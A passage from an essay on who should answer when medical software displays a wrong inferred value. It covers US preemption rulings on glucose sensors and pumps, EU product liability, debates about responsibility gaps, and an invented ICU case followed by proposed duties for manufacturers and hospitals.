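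If a patient argues that the software pulls its estimates toward the average, the manufacturer could fairly reply that it cannot remove this pull without adding noise. The patient would have a stronger case against the way the software displays its estimates. The manufacturer knows how uncertain each estimate is, and could show a range instead of a single number, or a warning when the signal is poor, at little cost per patient.

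She could also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of the danger. With the figures from the earlier blood pressure example, a patient whose screen shows 68 has about a 39% chance of a true pressure below 65. The manufacturer could truthfully report an average error of zero on the label without revealing this. A doctor who saw the 39% figure would probably be quicker to use the cuff.

Under the learned-intermediary rule, the manufacturer of a prescription product meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and does not have to warn the patient. According to Drug & Device Law, a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, the states are about as close to unanimous on this rule as on any doctrine in injury law. The rule makes sense for an unconscious patient in intensive care, who cannot read a label. If she later sued over an inadequate warning, she would have to show that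 a better one would have changed what her doctor did.

The reasoning behind the learned intermediary rule, which requires manufacturers to warn doctors rather than patients, is weaker for a glucose sensor, where the patient reads the number and decides on the dose. California softened the rule in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). A patient there can win by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have declined the treatment. The rule may still apply after a recall. Drug & Device Law reports that a federal court in Massachusetts applied it in August 2025 to a claim about a recalled heart device.

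Strict liability covers products, and US courts disagree about whether stand-alone software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. Software inside a monitor is easier to classify because the monitor is plainly a product. An injured patient can sue for negligence whether or not the software counts as a product.

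### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal preemption can end a claim against a US manufacturer before anyone examines the device. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing requirements related to a medical device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement because it in effect forces the manufacturer to change the product or pay damages. Patients can still bring ordinary malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals.

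In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. FDA had allowed the pacemaker on the market as substantially equivalent to an older device. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because FDA had checked the pacemaker for equivalence but had not set safety requirements for it, and FDA's manufacturing and labeling rules were too general to displace state law. The Court noted that an equivalence review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, the process for the riskiest devices.

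*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a man's coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval, which meant that FDA had examined its design and label in detail and the manufacturer could not change them without permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval created specific federal requirements and that the patient's claims would add to them.

A patient can still bring a parallel claim, which enforces a state duty that matches a federal one. For example, if a company built a pump differently from the approved design, a state claim over that fault adds no new requirement. But patients cannot sue simply because the company broke federal law, since enforcing that law is FDA's job. Courts call the room left for these claims a "narrow gap", because the company's conduct must violate federal law and also breach an independent duty under state law.

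Hudson (2026) describes a case that shows how narrow the grounds are for suing the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval. A man's approved insulin pump sounded an alarm that all deliveries had stopped and displayed an instruction to replace the cartridge. He died later that day. The manufacturer's inspection found that the fault was actually in the drive mechanism and that the pump had not logged it. In April 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed the last claims because the FDA had approved the alarms and the estate could not identify a specific requirement that the pump had violated. The court also saw no link between the wrong explanation and the death, because the alarm had correctly indicated that insulin delivery had stopped.

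The first reason would probably protect the maker of a device that displays a plausible wrong number and never sounds an alarm, but the second would not. Bexis (2025) reports a similar win for insulin pump makers in a California state court. Drug & Device Law has collected 729 opinions on premarket-approved devices and reports that the vast majority find preemption. A few courts have ruled otherwise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) let seven claims over a Nevro device proceed and dismissed only the claim for breach of implied warranties. *DiToto Is a Total Mess*, from Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers, argues that the judge wrongly started from a presumption against preemption.

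### *Dickson v. Dexcom* and the De Novo route

Neither Supreme Court case involved the De Novo route, by which a new type of device enters a lower risk class subject to special controls. The Hypotension Prediction Index and Dexcom's G6, a continuous glucose sensor, both reached the market this way. The main ruling on this route is *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, decided in July 2024 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana.

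Katelyn Dickson, a 29-year-old with type 1 diabetes, crashed her car at 65 miles an hour in October 2022. She said the G6 had failed to alert her that her glucose was dangerously low. Emergency staff measured it at 53 mg/dL. She was pregnant, and the user guide said not to use the device during pregnancy, but her doctor had recommended it. Dexcom had paid the doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022. The payments show a weakness of the learned-intermediary rule, which relies on the doctor to protect the patient, although nothing in the rulings establishes that they influenced the doctor's advice.

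The court held that the special controls for this type of sensor were specific enough to preempt her claims over the design, the warnings and an express warranty. Under the controls' performance standards, for instance, the manufacturer must show that more than 85% of sensor readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. The controls also require the label to state the sensor's accuracy in several glucose ranges and how often its alerts are correct, false or missing. A jury that demanded a better design or different warnings would be adding to these requirements.

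Dickson got one more chance to show that new information should have led Dexcom to change the label. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana permanently dismissed that claim too. She had relied on analyses of adverse event reports, which the court found insufficient because they did not establish a new or greater risk. This standard is hard to meet because patients rarely have other evidence and these errors usually go unreported. Tauber (2024), writing from the defense side, thinks the court was still too generous to Dickson. He argues that federal law never required Dexcom to change the label on its own, so a state could not require it either.

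Dexcom also argued that Dickson had agreed to arbitration by ticking a box in its phone app. The court disagreed, because the screen did not make clear that she was giving up claims about the sensor itself. People who wear sensors at home may face the same argument, but hospital patients rarely will.

### Rulings that agree and disagree

In *Higginbottom*, decided a month after the first *Dickson* ruling, an inferred value allegedly led to a death. According to the complaint, a boy put in a new G6 sensor one evening in August 2020, and it read far too high overnight. The next morning, when it read 218 mg/dL, he gave himself extra insulin from a Tandem pump, which received the sensor's readings and kept adding insulin. He passed out while driving and died in the crash.

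Judge Hayes held that federal law preempted the claims against Dexcom. It did not yet preempt the claims against Tandem, because the judge had to accept the family's allegation that this version of the pump had come through a lower-risk route. He still dismissed those claims, since most of the allegations were about Dexcom's sensor. He allowed the family to amend both sets of claims. The ruling shows how dividing a closed-loop system between companies can make it harder for an injured patient to hold either one liable, because the company that acted on a number can blame the company that produced it, which federal law may protect.

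The timing of FDA's regulation raises another problem with the ruling. FDA authorized the G6 in 2018 but did not publish the device's special controls as a regulation until February 2022, 18 months after the boy died. In *Tuttle v. Dexcom* (2021), a Georgia federal court declined to find preemption at an early stage of the case, partly because FDA had not yet published that regulation. Judge Hayes distinguished *Tuttle* because the regulation now existed.

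Other courts have found special controls too general for preemption. FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes *Desch v. Merz* (2023), in which a New York federal court refused to find preemption for a different De Novo device because its controls were not requirements specific to that device. In 2020 the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states reached a similar result about blood vessel filters, whose controls covered risks, such as infection, that many devices share.

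These trial-court rulings do not bind other courts. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predicted that the Supreme Court would reject preemption for De Novo devices. In June 2026, the Court held in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law barred a claim that Monsanto should have added a cancer warning to a label the government had approved (Reed Smith, *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, 2026). The Court relied heavily on *Riegel* and rejected the argument that new evidence could reopen the claim.

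*Durnell* makes Dickson's new-information argument even harder to win. But it leaves open whether special controls count as specific requirements, because the pesticide agency had approved the label's actual wording, while special controls mostly list what a label must cover. The dispute continued in 2026, when Drug & Device Law discussed another ruling on a De Novo device with special controls.

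*Dickson* should also be less persuasive for some other inferred values. The special controls for the Hypotension Prediction Index require the manufacturer to report how well the score predicts, but they set no minimum accuracy, so a jury that found the index too inaccurate would not contradict any threshold FDA had chosen. But the label must describe the index as adjunctive, so a claim that the label should have said something quite different could fail.

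### What the route to market means for a claim

| Route to market | Example | Design and warning claims against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Some automated insulin pumps | Usually blocked |
| De Novo, with special controls | Dexcom G6 | Blocked in *Dickson* and *Higginbottom*, but unsettled |
| Equivalence to an older device | Many hospital monitors | Usually possible, unless detailed special controls apply |
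| No FDA review | Exempt decision support | Possible, if the patient can prove a defect or negligence |

The woman in intensive care can probably sue the manufacturer of her finger-sensor monitor if the device reached the market as equivalent to an older one. If FDA had reviewed it more thoroughly, she might have no claim. Defenders of preemption argue that FDA's experts weigh a device's benefits for all patients, while a jury sees only the injured patient. That is a serious argument when FDA has studied a device closely, but it assumes that FDA looked at the error in question. FDA did not require a hypotension index to be compared with plain blood pressure.

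Preemption also gives manufacturers less protection against claims over manufacturing defects. The court in *Dickson* noted that the plaintiff had not accused Dexcom of faulty manufacturing or of breaking FDA's rules. Someone injured while using one of Abbott's faulty Libre 3 sensors could argue that it departed from its own specifications, which is closer to a parallel claim. They would still have to prove that a false reading caused the injury.

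The next judgments will probably come from lawsuits over glucose sensors. In early 2024, a notice filed in California state court listed 44 pending suits over Dexcom's G6, including *Higginbottom*, which had begun in state court before moving to federal court. A proposed class action filed in September 2025, *Levens et al v. Dexcom, Inc*, challenges how Dexcom marketed the G6 and its successor, the G7.

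### Product liability in Europe

In the European Union, a device's certificate is evidence that it is safe, but it does not block an injured patient's claim as preemption can in the United States. The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability law with Directive 2024/2853, under which a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries that a defective product causes. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device or delivered over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

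The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as validation results for patients with low pressure. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

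Another presumption is especially useful in cases about inferred values. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most member states, it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense is unlikely to work for shrinkage toward the average, because statisticians could have predicted it.

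The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A monitor that entered the market in 2024 stays under the old law, though a software update that substantially modifies it could bring it under the new one. Member states must adopt national laws by the same date. Drug & Device Law reports that Germany's work was well underway but that some states would miss the deadline. In a state that does, a patient generally cannot invoke the directive against a private company and must rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

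The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, such as importers. It does not change the rules for a doctor or hospital that used the product carelessly. To help with such claims, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. If the woman sued a European hospital for leaving the alarm at 65 mmHg, she would therefore have to prove fault and causation under the ordinary negligence rules of the hospital's country.

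## Who should answer for an inferred value

If federal law blocks a patient's claim against a manufacturer, she may sue her doctor instead, but that does not make the doctor more to blame. Who should answer for a wrong value depends on what each party knew and could have done about it.

### The case for holding the clinician accountable

Official guidance tends to point to the clinician. According to Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, NHS England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, likewise leaves ultimate responsibility with clinicians and their institutions. The argument for the clinician's part has four steps:

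1. The clinician makes the final decision.
2. The manufacturer told the clinician that the output is adjunctive.
3. The clinician could have checked it.
4. Someone who makes a decision freely, knows the risk and could have avoided the error should answer for the result.

Clinicians make the final decision when software only displays a value, but they may have little choice about using it. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, imagine a doctor whose national advisory body has endorsed a system, whose hospital has paid for it, whose insurer expects its use and whose patient wants it. Staff who see a reassuring value may also not draw a blood sample they would otherwise have drawn, without consciously deciding against it.

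The label warns clinicians that the output can be wrong, but not when. Smith and colleagues call this a "user beware" warning and think it can shift only part of the responsibility to clinicians, because a manufacturer can foresee that they will sometimes miss an error. That seems right, since a warning that applies equally to every reading gives no reason to doubt a particular one.

### Whether the clinician could have checked

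Suppose a doctor covers 12 children at night, and drawing and running a blood sample takes ten minutes. Checking every child's index every hour would take two hours of work per hour. The doctor could have checked any one reading but not all of them, and it is clear only in hindsight which one mattered. A fair investigator would ask whether anything at the time made that reading stand out.

Secret algorithms are another obstacle. Smith and colleagues point out that a doctor can question a colleague's reasoning but not how opaque software reached its result. Doctors learn both that the software can detect things they cannot and that they must catch its mistakes.

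Secrecy matters less for an inferred value than this suggests, because a doctor can use a blood sample to discover that a saturation is wrong without seeing the code. To decide when to take a sample, the doctor needs to know which inputs are missing and how much the number relies on the model. A manufacturer could disclose both without revealing its algorithm.

The lack of a reference measurement is the most serious obstacle. If a child has no suitable catheter, checking the index requires an invasive procedure with risks. The alternative is to examine the patient, but that depends on skills that software may erode. Große (2026), in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, recalls a cardiologist telling her that she might be among the last medical students to learn to listen to the heart properly.

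Even so, there is a good argument for holding clinicians responsible. Doctors have always worked with imperfect tests. A potassium result reads too high if blood cells burst in the tube, so doctors learn to doubt a high result when the patient looks well. Only someone at the bedside can consider a number together with the color of a child's skin and the drug she has just received. Patients would be worse off if nobody had a duty to do this.

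This argument establishes a duty, but a narrower one than its defenders want. Laboratories test their own machines and flag samples with burst cells. If a laboratory failed to flag such a sample, few people would blame the doctor for trusting the result. Doctors can work with imperfect tests partly because someone else answers for the test and tells them how it fails. A clinician who ignores a cold, gray child because the index is low should therefore answer for that decision, but not for the error in the index.

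### Whether anyone is responsible for the estimate

Perhaps nobody is responsible for the error. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen with machines that learn. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. An ordinary machine's manual gives its operator control by describing what the machine will do. The operator then answers for normal operation, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust, although society will not give up such machines.

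One of his examples, which closely resembles an inferred value, is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms. Having an expert confirm each diagnosis would solve the problem, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. Similarly, an index is most useful when staff cannot easily draw venous blood, and that same difficulty makes the index hard to check.

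Matthias's main argument applies poorly to most of the products discussed here because they do not rewrite their own rules at the bedside. A Bayesian index, for example, updates its estimate of the child's condition using fixed equations. Matthias also demands too much foresight. He dismisses statistical knowledge because a high success rate doesn't rule out a particular error. But a company that knows its index misses one low saturation in five can foresee that some children will be harmed, even if it can't tell which ones, and can design the display accordingly.

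Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, summarizes their arguments. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that doctors' unaided judgments are often opaque too, and people still hold doctors responsible for them. Köhler and colleagues treat opacity as one more factor to weigh when deciding whether to use a tool. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reply that these arguments rest on the assumption that current standards of care are good enough. They add that helping to cause a harm does not by itself make someone morally responsible for it.

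Giubilini shows that much of this dispute depends on what responsibility means. A doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong value owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame. There is therefore no gap in responsibility if the word means being answerable in this sense, though there may be one if it means blame.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss this as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, anyone who contributes to a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. With AI, that includes engineers, testers, regulators and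 users. Nobody can realistically hold them all to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The difficulty looks manageable for inferred values, because each party can reasonably be asked about its own part. The manufacturer can explain how the estimate went wrong, the hospital can explain why the software lacked data or staff lacked time, and the doctor can explain why they acted as they did. Sometimes all of them will have good answers and nobody will deserve blame. Matthias notes that society often shares the cost of such accidents, which is a reason to compensate the patient but not to blame someone.

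### Crumple zones and liability sinks

A more practical worry is that the person closest to the technology, its operator, gets all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

One of her cases involved an inferred value. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed the operators. Less attention went to the control room's designers and to the managers who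 had kept the plant running for weeks despite a recurring clog.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced the fault by the time the story became public.

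A wrong inferred value also gives staff little sign of trouble, which might protect them from blame as it protected those technicians. But it can protect them only if someone discovers the error, because otherwise it will appear from the record that a doctor failed to notice a child deteriorating.

Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about the law. They argue that the clinician may become a "liability sink" for software they do not control, absorbing legal blame as a heat sink absorbs a machine's heat. Suing a doctor is cheaper than proving a software defect, and the doctor's employer can pay. But the employer is usually liable only if the doctor is found at fault, and that finding can damage the doctor's career and sometimes their mental health. Although Lawton and colleagues infer this from the structure of English law and do not count actual cases, the incentives they describe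 are real.

They suggest that software should inform the conversation between doctor and patient instead of recommending a treatment. That would help with a program that tells a doctor to start insulin, but an inferred saturation already informs without recommending anything. As Smith and colleagues observe, even software that only presents probabilities can steer a doctor who cannot examine the calculation. A better remedy for inferred values is to tell the doctor how reliable each one is.

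### Four ways to assign responsibility

| Arrangement | Incentives | Fairness | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician responsibility | Encourages checking, but also defensive medicine | Fair if the clinician had reason to doubt the value | None if the clinician acted reasonably |
| Manufacturer responsibility for the estimate | Encourages better testing and displays | Fair for software faults, not for a hospital's broken network | Often requires costly proof of a defect |
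| Hospital or enterprise liability | Encourages audits, adequate staffing and careful buying | Fair if the hospital can recover costs from the manufacturer | One defendant, usually able to pay |
| No-fault compensation | Weak unless contributions depend on safety | Shares the cost of bad luck, but may let carelessness pass | Reaches the most patients |

Holding doctors responsible gives them a reason to check inferred values, but they cannot repair the software. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an Italian review, warns that fear of liability can lead doctors to reject AI recommendations even when following them would help the patient. The manufacturer has less reason to improve a product if someone else pays for its errors.

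The manufacturer should be responsible for the estimate partly because it can see patterns that nobody else can. Suppose a fault in how an index handles missing data injures four children a year across 200 hospitals. On average, each hospital would have one such injury every 50 years and would probably put it down to bad luck. The manufacturer could learn of all four injuries each year if hospitals reported them. But if it also had to pay for errors that hospitals cause, it might withdraw a product that helps more children than it harms.

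Under enterprise liability, the organization that runs a service pays for the injuries it causes, and the patient does not have to identify a careless employee. *Gaps in the Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a narrower proposal, in which a hospital is liable if it imposed a technology on its staff regardless of their views. That would give hospitals a reason to listen to nurses who distrust a monitor.

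In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects to strict enterprise liability. He argues that injury law exists so that victims of a wrong can hold the wrongdoer to account, and that a patient who cannot show a breach of duty has no such claim. This is a reasonable objection to treating every injury as a wrong, but a weaker one to making hospitals pay, because a legislature can require payment without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

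Sie favors a no-fault fund modeled on the US program for vaccine injuries. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a much broader scheme that New Zealand has had since 1974. Patients there cannot sue, but they can claim for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, given how ill they already were. Claims handlers gather the evidence, and patients can appeal. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, notes that Virginia and Florida already have limited no-fault schemes.

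A no-fault scheme would help many patients who could never prove a software defect. But it costs more because more people qualify, and critics say it weakens deterrence. Someone must also decide whether the treatment or the illness caused the injury. If a fund covered only AI injuries, a child harmed by a wrong index could receive money while a child harmed by a wrong laboratory result received none, and families would have to show which kind of error occurred. New Zealand avoids this by covering injuries from both kinds of error.

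Where patients must sue, it is probably best to make the hospital liable and let it recover from the manufacturer if a faulty estimate or display caused the harm. The patient then has to sue only one defendant, and the two organizations best able to prevent the error bear its cost. Doctors would still answer to their employer and licensing board for careless decisions. A broad no-fault scheme would compensate more people and may be better still, provided hospitals and manufacturers with worse records pay more into it.

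### A reassuring index with few inputs

In an invented case, an eight-month-old girl with two working ventricles is recovering from heart surgery. She is receiving epinephrine to strengthen her heartbeat and has a catheter from which staff can draw venous blood. Her screen shows an index of the probability that her venous saturation is below 40%.

At midnight a network fault stops most of her readings from reaching the index software, although her bedside monitor still shows them. Her last venous sample was taken at 5 p.m. The software keeps running its model of the body, which estimates her saturation at 62%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. That estimate gives an index of 8, but her true saturation is 38%.

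At 2 a.m. a doctor covering 14 beds sees the 8 and an acceptable blood pressure, and halves the epinephrine as the day team had planned. At 3:40 a nurse finds the girl cold and mottled. Her heart stops, and she survives with a brain injury.

| | Knew | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The index runs on its model when data are missing, and is then less accurate | How often hospital connections fail | The display, or whether to show a number at all |
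| Hospital | The connection had failed three times that month | What those failures did to the index | The network, night staffing and the rule for reducing support |
| Doctor | The index was 8 and adjunctive | The last sample was nine hours old | The timing of the dose reduction, by drawing blood first |
| Regulator | The accuracy figures the manufacturer submitted | How the screen looked with inputs missing | The conditions for clearance |
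| Parents | Their daughter was on a monitor | Little more | Almost nothing |

The manufacturer has the most to answer for. Holm and colleagues propose that incomplete data count as the system's error only if the system should have detected the gap. This software could easily have detected the gap, because it had to process whichever readings arrived. If a nurse had mislabeled a blood sample instead, the software might have been unable to detect the mistake, and the hospital would have had to answer for it.

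The hospital comes next, because it knew about the failing connection and let staff keep using the index. The doctor also has something to explain, because halving a heart drug is a planned decision and a blood sample was available within minutes. But nothing on the index screen distinguished this 8 from a well-supported one, and the unit had no rule requiring a blood test first. If most doctors there would have done the same, the unit's practice was mainly at fault. The doctor would deserve much more blame if the screen had warned of missing inputs, or if the girl had already been cold at 2 a.m.

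None of this proves that the index caused her injury, since she might have deteriorated on the full dose. The hospital and manufacturer owe her parents an explanation whether or not they owe damages.

### The same case with an automated pump

Now suppose that at 2 a.m. a pump automatically halves the epinephrine because the index has stayed below 10 for two hours. The doctor had switched the pump on and set its limits the evening before. No clinician decided on this dose, so the first step in the argument for clinician responsibility no longer holds for it. The doctor still answers for whether the girl was a suitable patient and whether the limits were sensible.

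More responsibility moves to the pump's manufacturer, because its controller treated an index value of 8 based on almost no data like any other 8. A safer controller would have held the dose steady and called for a blood sample. If another company made the index, the pump's manufacturer should have required a data-quality signal with the value, and the index's manufacturer should have supplied one. The hospital's responsibility hardly changes, because its connection failed in the same way.

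*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests making the developer liable for an autonomous tool used correctly, and the clinician liable for an assistive one. This rule is sensible for the pump but too harsh on the doctor who only read the index, because it assumes that clinicians can make a full assessment themselves.

A manufacturer also should not escape responsibility by returning control at the last moment. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. If the pump sounded its first alarm at 3:40, the doctor would have more than a second to respond, but the girl would already have been on too low a dose for well over an hour.

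Matthias argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack. In this case, though, the missing information was which readings had arrived, and the manufacturer could have shown that on the screen.

### Duties that follow

Manufacturers should mark inferred and imputed values so that nobody mistakes them for measurements. The mark should stay with the value when software copies it into the patient's record, where another program may use it. A mark alone would not have saved the girl, because the doctor knew the index was an estimate, but it would help a doctor who finds an imputed lactate among laboratory results.

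The screen should also show uncertainty and the age of important data. For the girl, it could have shown that her saturation was probably between 31% and 93% and that her last venous sample was nine hours old. A doctor would see that this range is too wide to justify reducing a drug.

When inputs are too sparse, the software should withhold its estimate and display the reason. To choose the cut-off, the manufacturer can remove inputs from test data, as Teele and colleagues did with the IDO2 index, and find the point where accuracy becomes unacceptable. If the cut-off is too strict, the screen will often be blank and staff may stop looking at it. In intensive care, a blank is still safer than a falsely reassuring number because it prompts someone to find out what is wrong.

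Regulators should require manufacturers to report how often the software withholds an estimate. An index that catches 80 of 100 low saturations has a sensitivity of 80%. If it then withholds an estimate in 15 of the 20 cases it used to miss, the manufacturer can exclude those cases and advertise a sensitivity of 94% (80 of 85). The index still detects only 80 low saturations, although the 15 missing estimates may prompt staff to test some of those children.

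Logs should record each displayed value, its uncertainty, the inputs used to infer it and their ages, the software version and any warnings. For a pump, they should also record every dose change and the reason for it. Hospitals need to be able to read the logs without the manufacturer's help, and injured patients should have access to them too. In the invented case, a log would show that the screen had given the doctor no warning. Without that log, the doctor might well become the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

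Finally, the hospital must keep the reference test available. That means enough staff to draw blood at night, a laboratory that returns results quickly, and a plan for patients without a suitable catheter.

### When to take a confirming measurement

Clinicians also need to know when a test is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the patient has the problem, such as a low venous saturation. In the earlier rule for checking a value, p was the probability that the value was wrong. Without a test, a doctor who does not treat has an expected loss of

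p × (loss from missing the problem)

and a doctor who treats has an expected loss of

(1 − p) × (loss from needless treatment)

Without a test, a sensible doctor would choose the option with the smaller loss. An accurate test avoids both errors, leaving only the cost of the test. The doctor should therefore measure when the smaller loss exceeds that cost.

Suppose the probability p that a patient has the problem is 0.2. Missing the problem carries a loss of 100, needless treatment a loss of 10, and the test a loss of 2. The expected loss is 20 without treatment and 8 with it. Both are more than 2, so the doctor should measure. With these losses, testing is worthwhile whenever p is between 2% and 80%. Below 2% it is better to leave the patient untreated, and above 80% it is better to treat without testing.

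The rule would have helped the girl even if the doctor had accepted her index without question. Keeping her on the full dose counts as treatment here. With p at 0.08, the expected losses are 8 for reducing the dose and 9.2 for keeping it, both well above the loss from taking a sample. If she had needed a new catheter whose risks raised the loss from testing to 15, measuring would not have been justified under the rule. The unit should work out such thresholds in advance, because a doctor looking after 14 patients at 2 a.m. will not do it.

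The rule assumes that the test is accurate and that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients with a displayed probability of 20% really have the problem. A modest error in the test may not matter. If the blood sample missed one low saturation in ten but gave no false alarms, the first example would have a remaining expected loss of 2. Adding the cost of 2 gives a total of 4, which is still less than 8.

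Poor calibration is more dangerous. If the screen shows 1% but the true rate among such patients is 10%, following the rule means skipping a test they need. A hospital that tested only under the rule would never sample patients whose displayed probability was below 2%, so it needs the scheduled blood samples recommended earlier to discover the mistake.
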